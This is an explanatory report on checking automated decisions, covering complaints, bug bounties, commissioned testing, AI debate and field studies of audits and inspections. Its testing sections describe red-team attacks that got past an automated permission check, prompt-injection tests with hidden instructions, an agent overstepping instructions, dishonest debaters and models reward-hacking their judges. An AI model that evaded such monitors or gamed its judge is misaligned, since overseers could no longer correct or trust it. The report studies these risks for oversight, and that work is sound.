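According to the European Commission, users have challenged about 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems since 2024, and platforms reversed about 30% of them, or almost 50 million. As with Medicare Advantage, this reversal rate does not show that 30% of all moderation decisions were wrong, because users challenged only a small fraction of them.

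Users can also take a dispute to an independent body certified under the DSA, usually free or for a small fee. In the first half of 2025 these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. Their rulings do not bind the platforms. Some of the reversals were made by default, because one of the bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, rules for the user when a platform fails to supply the disputed post. The disputes are also very few compared with the millions of internal complaints. An independent body could learn more about a platform's complaint handling by reviewing a random sample of the complaints the platform rejected than by reviewing only the disputes users bring to it.

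### When complaints cost nothing to write

Language models have made complaining much easier. Free tools such as Fight Health Insurance draft appeals against insurers' denials, and any general chatbot can explain a refusal letter, identify the rule it relies on and write a reply. This especially helps people who struggle with official language, but it does nothing for people who never learn of a decision.

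Reviewers learn less from a complaint that took little effort to write, because it no longer shows that the claimant cared enough about the refusal to spend a day disputing it. A language model drafting a complaint can also invent facts or cite rules that do not exist, so a polished letter is weak evidence that its contents are true.

Suppose claimants in the benefits agency challenge 4% of the 3 million denials, or 120,000 a year, and half of them win. Reviewing these complaints takes 30,000 hours, almost all the reviewers' time. Claimants then start using AI tools, and the number of complaints triples to 360,000. Many of the additional cases are weaker, so the share that would win falls to 30%, but the number of justified complaints rises from 60,000 to 108,000. A manager who watched only the overturn rate would think the system had improved, when more of the people it wrongly denied had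 complained. The agency would need 90,000 hours to review all the complaints properly, and without more staff it would build up a backlog.

The agency could ask a model to sort complaints by the document, rule and software version involved. If 5,000 complaints dispute the rejection of a landlord's letter, reviewers can read 50 of the files and find the fault. They should count affected files rather than complaints, since thousands of people may use the same popular template whether or not it applies to them. Sorting can help reviewers locate errors even when complaints are easy to send and each one reveals little.

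Letting a model reject complaints is riskier, because it will reject valid ones if it misreads landlords' letters in the same way as the system that issued the denials. The agency can test for this by having reviewers examine a random sample of the complaints the model would reject, without showing them its decision. Making complaints harder to file would also reduce the workload, but a fee or a long form would mostly deter people with little money or time, whatever the merits of their case.

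## Adversarial challenge

Complaints come from people who believe a decision has hurt them. An organisation can also require people who haven't been hurt to look for its mistakes, or reward them for finding some. These challengers can search for errors that rarely produce complaints, such as benefits granted by mistake. Random audits could find those errors too, but challengers look where failure seems most likely.

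Suppose the benefits agency has just installed the software update that makes its system reject landlords' letters. The fault affects 0.3% of claims, so reviewers would need to read about 1,000 random cases, which would take 250 hours, for a 95% chance of seeing it. A challenger who suspects that the update changed how the system reads documents can submit one test claim with a landlord's letter and see the denial within minutes. However many claims challengers submit, though, they will find the fault only if they think to include such a letter.

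A successful test shows that a fault exists but not how common it is. If the challenger invents 200 awkward claims and the system gets 30 wrong, the 15% error rate reflects the challenger's ingenuity as much as the system's accuracy. To learn how many real claimants the fault has hurt, the agency has to search its logs or audit a random sample of decisions.

### Lawyers, dissenting judges and opposition parties

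Courts are designed to rely on each side's lawyer to look for weaknesses in the other side's case, so the judge does not have to find them alone. Lawyers do this because they owe a duty to their clients and want to win, but the same duty limits what their search achieves. If a benefits agency offers to pay a claimant in full the day before the hearing, the claimant's lawyer will usually recommend accepting, and the court never rules on the fault the lawyer found.

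Judges also challenge one another. A dissent on a US appeals court can alert the Supreme Court that the other judges have departed from its doctrine. Cameron and Gordon describe an argument by Cross and Tiller that the prospect of such a dissent may deter those judges from departing.

Opposition politicians want the government's jobs. As Cameron and Gordon point out, an election has one winner, so any blunder by the person in office helps the challenger. A challenger will attack a government for building a useless bridge as readily as for neglecting a necessary one, and will keep quiet if it chose well. A trade association has a narrower interest. Civil engineers will always report that roads and bridges need more money, so voters learn little from their report unless they can check it.

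If opposition members behave the same way at oversight hearings, they have a reason to expose both mistaken grants and mistaken denials. But they want errors that embarrass the government, and one payment to a millionaire may embarrass it more than 30,000 rejected letters.

### Rewards for reported faults

Many software companies pay outsiders who report security flaws, an arrangement called a bug bounty. The benefits agency could offer rewards for finding faults in its AI system and let people look for them in a test copy that contains only invented claims. The agency would not have to guess who is good at finding faults.

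Suppose a thorough search takes $2,000 worth of a researcher's time and has a 10% chance of finding a fault. A reward of $20,000 covers the researcher's effort on average. If the system improves and the chance falls to 2%, the reward has to rise to $100,000. The agency still expects to pay about $2,000 per search, because it pays only when someone finds a fault. This avoids much of the expense of rewarding reviewers for every correct decision. But researchers take more of the risk. If 49 out of 50 searches earn nothing, many researchers would want a higher reward or look for other work.

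The terms of the reward also determine what researchers look for. If the agency paid for each wrong decision, a researcher could submit thousands of test claims that all triggered the same fault. Paying once for each distinct fault, and more for faults that affect more claimants, gives researchers a reason to keep looking for new ones. False reports can also waste reviewers' time, since a language model can write a convincing description of a fault that does not exist. The agency can limit this by accepting only reports that include a test claim it can rerun.

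When nobody claims a reward, the system may be sound, or the search may have been poor. The agency can test which is more likely by planting faults in the test copy. If researchers find eight of ten planted faults and nothing else, there are probably few real faults left that are about as hard to find as the planted ones.

### Commissioned testers

An organisation can also hire testers to attack its system. In 2026 Anthropic had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, test the automated check that now replaces most permission prompts in Claude Code. Apollo inserted invented attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of those that got through. After Anthropic improved the check, Apollo tested it again, partly with attacks Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets, the share of attacks the check missed fell from 12% to 7%.

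The unseen attacks matter because a check fitted only to the attacks Apollo had shared would stop all of those and be no better at stopping new ones. On the unseen set, the improved check caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Testers should therefore repeat old attacks after a repair as well as trying new ones.

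The 7% comes from attacks that Apollo designed to get past the check, so it doesn't measure how often the check misses dangerous actions in ordinary use. Anthropic considers these attacks more malicious than anything its AI agent would do unprompted. Even so, the miss rate in ordinary use may not be lower. An earlier version of the check missed 17% of a small set of real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions.

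A clean result from a commissioned test is also hard to interpret. Anthropic hired a second company, Trajectory Labs, to test whether instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads could make it harm its user. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the current Claude models with the automated check switched on. However, Trajectory Labs had refined its attacks against an older Claude model, and an attacker who refined them against the current ones might succeed. The result therefore does not support the estimate an auditor could make after finding no errors in 720 random cases, which is an error rate below about 0.4%.

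### How AI debate works

Human testers may be unable to judge an AI system's answer if the subject is too difficult for them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training a second AI system to expose the weaknesses:

1. Two AI systems receive the same question.
2. Each states its answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
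5. The winner gains what the loser loses, and training makes the winner's behaviour more likely.

The proposal rests on the claim that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a system that lies is easy to beat, so both systems should learn to be honest. Both may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood.

Debates can be short because the systems examine only the part of a claim they disagree about. Suppose one system states that exactly 9.5 million of the benefits agency's 10 million decisions are correct, and the other disagrees. The first must then give the number of correct decisions in each half of the list. If its total is wrong, at least one of these two numbers is wrong. The opponent picks a half with a wrong count, the first system divides it again, and after at most 24 divisions they are arguing about a single decision, which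 a reviewer can check in 15 minutes.

Irving and colleagues use the same method to count prime numbers. They also analyse an idealised judge who can make only quick checks, meaning checks whose length grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. They prove that this judge can verify an answer to any problem in NP, the class of problems where a correct answer comes with a short proof. With two perfect debaters, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that contains NP, is probably much larger, and includes perfect play in many board games.

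"AI Safety via Debate" first reports an experiment in which an image classifier acted as the judge. The classifier saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit, and it identified 59.4% of digits correctly when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the honest program won 88.9% of the time. Neither program could lie about what a pixel showed, which made deception harder than it would be in words.

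Irving and colleagues had doubts about human judges, who may believe what they already want to believe or lose track of a long argument. Training a system to be convincing also sounds like training it to deceive.

### What judges gain from a debate

Two recent experiments tested whether debate can correct people's existing beliefs. Both compared debate with a single AI adviser that argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong about half the time.

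*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) recruited 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19. Participants judged whether factual claims about the disease were true, before and after questioning either two AI debaters or one adviser. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used little-known scientific and technological developments as topics. About half of the 507 participants started with a false belief about the topic.

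| Arrangement | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate and weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate helped in both experiments, but a single adviser did not. Among Rahman and colleagues' participants who began with the right answer, only 49% kept it when the adviser argued against it.

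After debate, judges in Carro and colleagues' experiment were right only 57.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. With roughly 100 people in each arrangement, that figure has a margin of error of about ten points, so judges may have done little better than guessing, although they improved significantly on their own first answers. Combining several judges' votes helped more, but letting them discuss the debate afterwards added nothing. Judges who were at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time, but they made only 28% of the judgements. An organisation could accept these confident verdicts more readily and send the others for closer review.

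Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI system would save time, but the results are mixed. Carro and colleagues found that when judges had no beliefs planted in them beforehand, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9% under the same conditions, though this drop could be due to chance. Increasing a panel of AI judges from three to seven did not significantly improve its decisions.

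In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) paired strong AI debaters with weaker AI judges on programming and logic problems, and had a critic say whether a proposed solution was right. The critic helped in three of five pairings. In those three, it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked what it said. In one of the other two pairings, the judge did its own checking in at least 67% of the correct verdicts examined when there was no critic, but in at most 31% when there was one. It began to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Where the critic helped, its first statement provided almost all of the benefit, so an organisation may need only one critique per decision.

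Debate may be more useful during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge, and its scores rose while its answers got worse. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and stayed close to its peak. But in early trials the critic also learned to exploit the judge, which favoured long critiques, and won almost every time. Limiting critiques to 150 words or fewer solved this but left less room for useful explanation.

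These experiments offer only partial support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that AI systems argue more persuasively for positions that match their own beliefs, which fits the claim. However, its questions were matters of opinion, so it could not test whether judges reached the truth.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

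In the dispute over 10 million decisions, the opponent wins only if it knows which half of the list contains the false number, and it may not know. Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that when they ran debates between people about physics problems, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate.

In one simplified example, both debaters know that a very large number is not prime. The dishonest debater picks a value and claims that the number has no prime factor below that value and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater cannot tell which without factoring the number, which may be practically impossible. The honest debater can only say, "One of these is wrong, but I don't know which," and a dishonest debater would say the same about a sound argument. A judge who checks individual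 steps will nearly always find them correct, whether the argument is sound or flawed.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose changing the opponent's task. One system, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives the probability that each claim is true. The prover must then show that one of these probabilities is too high or too low. If neither system can find a flaw, the estimator wins, so the prover gains nothing by hiding an error from both.

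This also causes some correct arguments to fail. Suppose a conclusion depends on 100 independent steps, and the estimator gives each a 99% chance of being right. The chance that all of them are right is only 37%, so the judge would reject the conclusion even if every step were sound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success for an honest prover only if it can find an argument that small changes in these probabilities would not overturn. In July 2026, they corrected an error in their definition of this condition. Their mathematical proof concerns idealised debaters and does not show how well people could judge such a debate.

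A debater can also mislead a judge without saying anything false. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows in a mathematical model that a debater can win honestly while choosing statements that convey something unrelated to the question. Suppose an AI system correctly defends a thousand denials of benefits, each time picking true facts that draw attention to the claimant's nationality. Every verdict is right, yet the reviewer may come to distrust a whole group. In the model, a slight slant in each round goes unpunished, but its effect accumulates over many rounds. Holland and colleagues suggest having the cross-examiner compare statements across rounds to detect a persistent slant. This makes the tactic harder to use but gives the judge more to check.

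### When one side is stronger

A challenge is a weak test if the challenger is outmatched. An insurer can send specialist lawyers to a hearing where the patient has none, and the judge will hear a stronger case from the insurer whether or not the insurer is right. The usual remedy is to pay for the weaker side's representation.

Irving and colleagues propose using the same model for both AI debaters so that they are equally capable. But two copies of a model may share a blind spot. An organisation could reduce this risk by using another developer's model as the challenger, provided it is about as capable.

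The original theory also assumed that an honest debater had unrealistic computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed rules under which the honest side can win with a manageable amount of computation, even against an opponent with exponentially more. However, the rules require debaters to write out their whole argument in steps that a person could check. In a dispute over a computer program, they would have to explain how every part of the program works.

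### Who picks the challenger and who must respond

Commissioned testers usually depend on the organisation they test. Anthropic chose both of its testers, and one of the results favoured it over a competitor. The attacks that never succeeded against Anthropic's models succeeded 5.83% of the time against an OpenAI model with a similar check. The comparison may be sound, but Anthropic commissioned it. Testers can also have other interests. Apollo Research says in *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) that it wants to run more such tests for AI developers, and it also sells software for monitoring AI agents. It therefore has a reason to please its customers and another to show that existing monitors need improvement.

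An experiment in Gujarat sought to make pollution auditors more independent by having someone other than the plants they audited assign and pay them. The same remedy would suit commissioned testers. Rewards open to anyone help in another way, because the benefits agency cannot keep a harsh critic from taking part, although it could still refuse to pay.

Even an excellent challenger achieves little if nobody has to act on what they find. A court can order an agency to change its decision, but the order may cover only one claimant. An opposition party can embarrass a minister and a tester can write a report, but both may then have to wait for someone else to act. Anthropic made the changes that Apollo Research recommended, but another company could pay for a test and ignore the results.

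The benefits agency could decide how it will respond to faults before challengers start looking for them. For example, a named official would have to reply in writing within two weeks of a challenger demonstrating a fault. The system could not deny any claim of the affected kind until the repair had passed tests that only the challenger had seen. Apollo Research expects to repeat its tests when developers release new versions of their monitors. The agency should do the same after each software update, because an update can bring back a fault that was previously fixed.

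## Studies that compare audits, inspections and complaints

The evidence on approvals, audits, complaints and adversarial tests mostly comes from separate settings, so it does not show which method works best on a given problem. A few researchers have compared methods directly in road building, pollution and workplaces rather than AI, and some assigned the methods at random.

### Village roads in Java

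*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) compared government audits with monitoring by local people in 608 Indonesian villages. Each village was about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel, typically with a grant of about $8,800. An elected team bought the materials, hired the workers and explained its spending at three public meetings. The team could steal by listing more rock on the receipts than the supplier had delivered, or by asking neighbours to work for nothing and billing the project for their wages.

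To measure theft, Olken had to find out what each road had really cost. Engineers dug ten holes at random points along each finished road, measured the layers of material and multiplied by the road's length and width. Surveyors collected local prices from suppliers and recent buyers, and asked workers which tasks the project had paid for and at what wage. Some material always disappears during construction, so Olken's team also built four short test roads with known quantities and used them to allow for normal losses. The measure of missing spending was:

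*missing share = ln(reported cost) − ln(estimated actual cost)*

If a village reported $8,000 for a road that the engineers valued at $6,300, the formula gives 0.24, or roughly 24%, which was about the average. The level depends on the allowance for normal losses, so differences between groups of villages are more reliable than the level itself.

Before construction began, Olken randomly chose some areas where the government would audit every project in the study. Elsewhere the chance of an audit stayed at about 4%. In a separate draw, some villages received hundreds of invitations to the public meetings, and others received invitations with an anonymous comment form. Villagers in Java consider it rude to attend without an invitation, so a village head can normally fill a meeting with supporters by inviting them.

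| Measure | Missing share without it | Missing share with it |
|---|---|---|
| Certain audit | 27.7% | 19.2% |
| Invitations | 25.2% | 23.0% |
| Invitations and comment forms | 25.2% | 22.8% |

Audits reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points. Estimates ranged from 4.8 to 9.1 points, depending on the statistical method and whether they included extras such as culverts. The lowest estimate could be due to chance, as could the small reductions from invitations and comment forms.

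The threat of an audit seems to account for most of the effect. Villages that had already been audited once during construction did no better than villages still waiting for their first audit, and the engineers measured all the roads before the final audits. The effect was largest where the village head faced re-election within two years.

Auditors found problems in 90% of the villages, but these were mostly paperwork faults, such as missing receipts, that could not prove theft. This may explain why almost a fifth of the money still went missing in villages that were certain of an audit. Some corruption may also have moved to where the auditors did not look. In audited villages, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road. Olken thinks this was probably favouritism, but the officials may have wanted workers they trusted.

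The audits were still worth their cost, since each one cost about $335 and reduced theft by about $468. Olken suggests that auditing a quarter or half of the villages might have achieved most of the benefit for much less money.

### Why villagers protected wages but not gravel

The invitations raised attendance by about 15 people per meeting, or roughly 40%. They also reduced missing wages by 14 to 22 percentage points, but made no difference to missing materials. Materials made up 68% of reported spending on the roads and unskilled labour only 20%, so total missing spending hardly changed.

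Olken's explanation is that a worker who exposes stolen wages may get the money back. A villager who exposes missing gravel gets a slightly better road, shared with about 2,500 other adults, and may make an enemy of the village head. Everyone therefore has a reason to let somebody else report the missing gravel, which economists call free-riding.

Two findings count against another possible explanation, that villagers found it easier to see what workers earned than how much rock had arrived. Villagers' suspicions of corruption were related to inflated prices for materials but not to missing wages, so they do not seem to have known more about wages. Invitations also reduced missing wages less where more of the workers lived in other villages and could not attend the meetings. Olken treats the second finding as speculative because the villages had not chosen their workers at random.

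The results of the comment forms depended on who handed them out. Missing spending fell by five to nine percentage points when schoolchildren took the forms home, but did not fall when neighbourhood heads distributed them. The comments on the heads' forms were also more favourable, even though more money was missing. The heads had apparently given the forms to people who supported the project.

The benefits agency could expect a similar pattern. A claimant who loses a month's rent has a personal reason to complain, as the road workers did, but few people will complain about a fault that costs each claimant $2. The offices that make the decisions also should not control who hears about the complaints procedure.

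### When audits discourage participation

Olken's averages combine villages that expected an audit with villages that did not. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) reanalyzed the same data in *Monitoring Corruption* and separated the two groups. They pooled invitations with and without comment forms, and focused on those sent through schools.

| | No audit | Certain audit |
|---|---|---|
| No invitations | 30.3% missing | 19.2% missing |
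| Invitations through schools | 21.2% missing | 20.1% missing |

Audits and participation each reduced missing spending by roughly ten percentage points on their own. If the effects had added up, villages with both would have lost about 10% of the money, but they lost 20.1%. After allowing for differences between areas, Gonzalez and colleagues estimate that participation reduced missing spending by 8.3 points where there was no audit and by almost nothing where there was one. They also calculate that participation alone was almost three times as cost-effective as audits alone.

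Their explanation is that villagers make less effort when they expect professionals to do the job. Invitations brought 12.9 more ordinary villagers to each meeting in villages without an audit, and 10.5 more in villages with one. The difference between those two increases could be due to chance. In villages without an audit, invitations also led villagers to raise more problems and made serious responses, such as replacing a supplier, more likely. Invitations had neither effect in villages with an audit, and these differences are less likely to be due to chance.

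Audits and participation may also have prevented the same thefts, leaving only those that neither could prevent. This would produce the same table even if villagers had not lost interest. The reanalysis divides an old experiment into small groups, so its estimates are less certain than Olken's main result. Gonzalez and colleagues also caution that they cannot tell from their data whether the two methods are substitutes in general, because every audited village received the same kind of audit.

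An organisation that combines methods should therefore measure their joint effect instead of adding up their separate effects. It should also describe its audits carefully. If the benefits agency announced that independent auditors check its decisions, a wrongly refused claimant might wait for them to find the error, although the auditors would probably never see the case. The agency could state in each refusal letter that audits examine only about 1% of claims and that claimants who disagree should complain.

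### Random inspections and inspectors' judgement

Olken's audits covered every project in the chosen areas, but most regulators can visit only a few sites and have to decide which ones. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, the Indian state where they had also tested new rules for paying auditors. They doubled the inspection rate for a random group of industrial plants and required the regulator to assign the extra inspections at random.

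The random inspections improved the plants' compliance only slightly, and they found fewer extreme polluters than the inspections the regulator chose for itself. The regulator chose to inspect half the plants less than once a year but might make ten visits a year to those it expected to pollute most. Duflo and colleagues built a mathematical model of these choices and estimated that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. They also concluded that the regulator had poor information about which plants polluted, so better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

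Studies of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) found larger benefits from random inspections. OSHA and its state partners inspect less than 1% of the workplaces they oversee each year, about the same share as the benefits agency's reviewers can examine. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces in California with 409 similar ones. Injuries fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26%.

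This study was not a full experiment, because the researchers did not know which workplaces had been in the original draw and had to choose a comparison group themselves. The US Department of Labor's review of *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* rates the evidence as moderate for this reason.

The same researchers later studied a national programme in which OSHA listed workplaces with high injury rates and chose by lottery which ones to inspect. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimates that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9%.

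The analysis the researchers had planned in advance found a smaller and less certain effect. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, reports a 4% reduction in injuries at inspected workplaces, or 0.8 injuries per inspection over about four years, which narrowly missed statistical significance. This estimate is probably too low, because OSHA later inspected 24% of the workplaces that had lost the lottery. Inspections probably do prevent injuries, but the 9% figure makes the size of the effect look more certain than it is.

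Random inspections may have achieved more in the United States than in Gujarat because OSHA chose at random from workplaces that were likely to be dangerous. In Gujarat, inspectors visited many randomly chosen plants that the regulator had good reason not to inspect.

OSHA could still have chosen better. Its programme used injury rates from two years earlier, and a single bad year could put a workplace on the list after it had fixed the problem. Johnson and colleagues estimated how many injuries the same number of inspections would have prevented under other rules. An economics blog post, Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024), quotes the results and describes the simplest alternative as an average over four years:

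| How OSHA could choose workplaces | Injuries prevented, compared with the actual programme |
|---|---|
| Injury records over four years | 1.9 times as many |
| Machine-learning prediction of future injuries | 2.1 times as many |
| Machine-learning prediction of how many injuries an inspection would prevent | 2.2 times as many |

Most of the gain came from using more years of data, a rule that a regulator can easily explain. The last rule, unlike the others, aims to select the workplaces where an inspection would prevent the most injuries. *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2024) recommends this approach because a workplace can have many injuries that an inspection would do little to prevent. For the benefits agency, that could mean prioritizing a fault it can repair over a more common one that it can't.

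The estimates for Gujarat and OSHA come from models, since neither regulator tried the alternative rules. The OSHA estimates were possible only because OSHA had used a lottery to choose which workplaces on the list to inspect. A regulator that stopped using random selection altogether would find it harder to check whether its targeting still worked.

### Where workers complain

Regulators can also use complaints to choose where to send inspectors. This works well if people complain most where violations are most common. David Weil, a former head of the US government's Wage and Hour Division, and Amanda Pyles tested whether they do in their 2005 article *Why Complain?*. Rutgers University (2020), which applied their method to San Francisco, reports that they found little overlap between the industries with the highest complaint rates and those with the highest violation rates.

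*Exploring the Complaints and Compliance Gap under U.S. Workplace Policies* finds that employers' compliance with wage and safety laws explains only a relatively small part of complaint activity. Complaints may track injuries more closely than wage violations. Grittner and Johnson reported in 2020 that local industries with higher injury rates tended to have more complaints.

More recent research shows that workers report few violations to the government. In *Labor Standards Compliance and Worker Complaints*, Weil, Costa and Schneider (2026) surveyed workers in American shops and restaurants and found that 38% had experienced a violation of labour standards. Of the workers who had experienced a violation, 26.5% complained, mostly to their own managers, and 1.4% reported it to a state or federal agency. That is about five reports to the government for every 1,000 workers surveyed.

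These workers often had a personal stake, since many violations involved their own pay, but they feared retaliation. Unionised workers complained to the government about eight times as often. Protection from retaliation is a plausible reason for the difference, though the comparison does not prove that unions caused it.

Complaints can still do good when they come from only some of the affected workplaces. *When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide* states its conclusion in its subtitle, "Deterring Worker Complaints Worsens Workplace Safety". The US labour department tries to make up for missing complaints by aiming its own investigations at low-wage industries with a record of violations and workers who are unlikely to complain, as GAO's *Fair Labor Standards Act* describes.

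### Which results depend on fear of punishment

Most of the improvements in these studies came from people who could expect consequences. Officials in Java stole less because they expected an audit, and employers who receive an inspection may fix hazards partly to avoid a fine. An AI system does not face such consequences, so there is no reason to expect that announcing an audit would produce the same eight-point reduction in its errors. These experiments also did not measure how much the threat of an audit would influence the people who build and operate AI systems.

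However, an OSHA inspection mainly improves the inspected workplace, whereas one repair to an AI system can improve all its later decisions. The percentages from these studies could therefore be too high or too low for AI, and organisations should not use them as forecasts.

Findings about the people who report problems apply more directly to AI systems, because claimants may still free-ride, fear retaliation or leave the work to auditors when software decides their claims. The advantage of targeting also does not depend on fear of being inspected, provided that errors are concentrated in some kinds of cases and the organisation can identify them.

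### Kinds of drift and the methods that find them

The table compares how well each method detects five kinds of drift. "Measured" means researchers or auditors have counted errors, losses or reports of a similar kind, usually in work done by people. "Inferred" means the judgement rests on arithmetic or on how the method works. The measured entries for wrongful approvals come from American agencies' audits of their own payments and from Ban and Hill's count of legislators' contacts with agencies. Only two measured entries come from AI systems: the dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers approved, and the attacks that Apollo Research got past Anthropic's automated check. The entry for audits and deliberate concealment comes from a study in Java, where the reduction in losses depended on officials' fear of being caught.

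| Kind of drift | Approving each decision | Sampling audits | Complaint-triggered review | Adversarial challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common small errors | Weak, because reviewers tire (inferred) | Strong, and shows how common they are (measured) | Weak, because each person loses little (inferred) | Can find the cause but not the frequency (inferred) |
| Rare grave errors | Weak among routine requests (measured), better with few cases and enough time (inferred) | Weak, because few enter the sample (inferred) | Strong if the victim notices and can complain in time (inferred) | Finds some that an automated check misses (measured) |
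| Harm to a small group | Weak, because each case looks isolated (inferred) | Strong only if auditors sample the group separately (inferred) | Unreliable, because many victims stay silent (measured) | Strong if someone thinks to test the group's cases (inferred) |
| Wrongful approvals | Possible if reviewers also check grants (inferred) | Strong if the sample includes grants (measured) | Weak, because few people object (measured) | Useful if the rewards cover them (inferred) |
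| Deliberate concealment | Weak if reviewers see only what the system shows them (inferred) | Reduces it among people, but some may move elsewhere (measured) | Better for personal losses than for shared ones (measured) | Useful if challengers have independent evidence (inferred) |

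## Dividing limited review time

The benefits agency needs several ways of checking decisions because each misses some kind of drift that another can find. They all draw on the same 32,000 hours of reviewer time, which the agency can assign where they do the most good.

### What one more review is worth

A review does good directly when it corrects the decision under review, and indirectly when it reveals a fault that affects other decisions:

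*value of a review = chance of error × harm avoided × catch rate + value of what it reveals about similar cases*

Suppose a wrong decision costs somebody $1,000 on average, wrongly ending a patient's nursing care does harm equivalent to $50,000, and reviewers catch 80% of the errors they see. The table shows only the direct value.

| How a reviewer spends 15 minutes | Chance of error | Harm avoided | Direct value |
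|---|---|---|---|
| Reads a random claim | 5% | $1,000 | $40 |
| Reads a claim that a risk model flagged | 20% | $1,000 | $160 |
| Reads a complaint | 50% | $1,000 | $400 |
| Does a quarter of an hour-long check before nursing care ends | 5% | $50,000 | $500 |

Random audits are worth more once the agency counts what they reveal, although these figures make them look like a waste of time. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a fault as large as the one with landlords' letters has appeared since the last audit, and that nothing else would expose it. The fault would cost 30,000 claimants $1,000 each. If it exists, reviewers who read 1,000 random claims have a 91% chance of catching it, which makes each of those reviews worth about $2,700. Another 1,000 reviews would help only if the first 1,000 had missed the fault, so they are worth about $250 each, and a third 1,000 are worth about $22 each.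 The agency should therefore do some random audits before anything else, then give most of the remaining time to other work. After a software update, the first audits become valuable again.

The harm avoided also depends on whether anyone can correct the error. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of choosing which AI answers to check. Half of the 720 answers were wrong, and reviewers had time to check 144. Choosing the answers most likely to be wrong filled almost the whole queue with wrong answers, but reviewers could correct only about 43 of them from the available evidence. When the ranking also considered how correctable and how serious each error was, the queue included about 102 correctable errors. However, Park and colleagues had inserted the errors themselves and decided which kinds counted as correctable. Their ranking also left more of the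 serious errors unchecked, because those were often the hardest to correct. A benefits agency should still review serious errors that take longer to fix.

### Splitting 128,000 reviews

One reasonable division gives 40,000 reviews to audits, 60,000 to complaints and 28,000 to cases that automated flags or challengers bring up:

| Use | Reviews a year |
|---|---|
| Random audits of all claims, 3,800 a quarter | 15,200 |
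| Audits of 20 separate groups, 300 claims each per quarter | 24,000 |
| Old cases read again, to check that reviewers' standards have not changed | 800 |
| Complaints | 60,000 |
| 2,000 denials that would end nursing care, at an hour each | 8,000 |
| Claims flagged by a risk model | 18,000 |
| Faults reported by challengers | 2,000 |

The quarterly audit is large enough to detect a rise in the error rate from 2% to 3%. The group audits would measure a 5% error rate to within about 2.5 points, which is precise enough to identify a group that the system treats much worse than others.

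Flagged claims deserve a share of review time because a good flag can find far more errors than random selection. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) reports that the 5% of decisions with the highest bias scores included 55% of the candidates harmed by bias, while a random 5% included about 6%. The other 45% of harmed candidates were not flagged, so flags cannot replace audits.

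If 1.5% of the 3 million people denied complain, the agency receives 45,000 complaints, and reviewing them takes 75% of the time set aside for complaints. Reviewers would correct about 18,000 wrong denials this way, compared with about 1,600 wrong decisions through all the audits. A manager who counted only corrections would be tempted to cut the audits, but the agency would then have no way to find faults that nobody complains about.

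If 4.5% complain, the agency receives 135,000 complaints. Its reviewers can complete 60,000 reviews a year, so even if they did nothing else, 75,000 complaints would still be waiting at the end of the year. Clearing them would take another 15 months even if no new ones arrived.

### Why waits grow before capacity is full

When 1.5% of people complain, the agency should leave the remaining 15,000 complaint reviews as spare capacity. Complaints arrive unevenly, and reviewers cannot save free hours from quiet days for busy ones. The fuller their schedules are, the less time they have to clear the backlog from a busy day.

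Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard result from queueing theory to describe this:

*average wait = u / (1 − u) × (1 + v) / 2 × average time per case*

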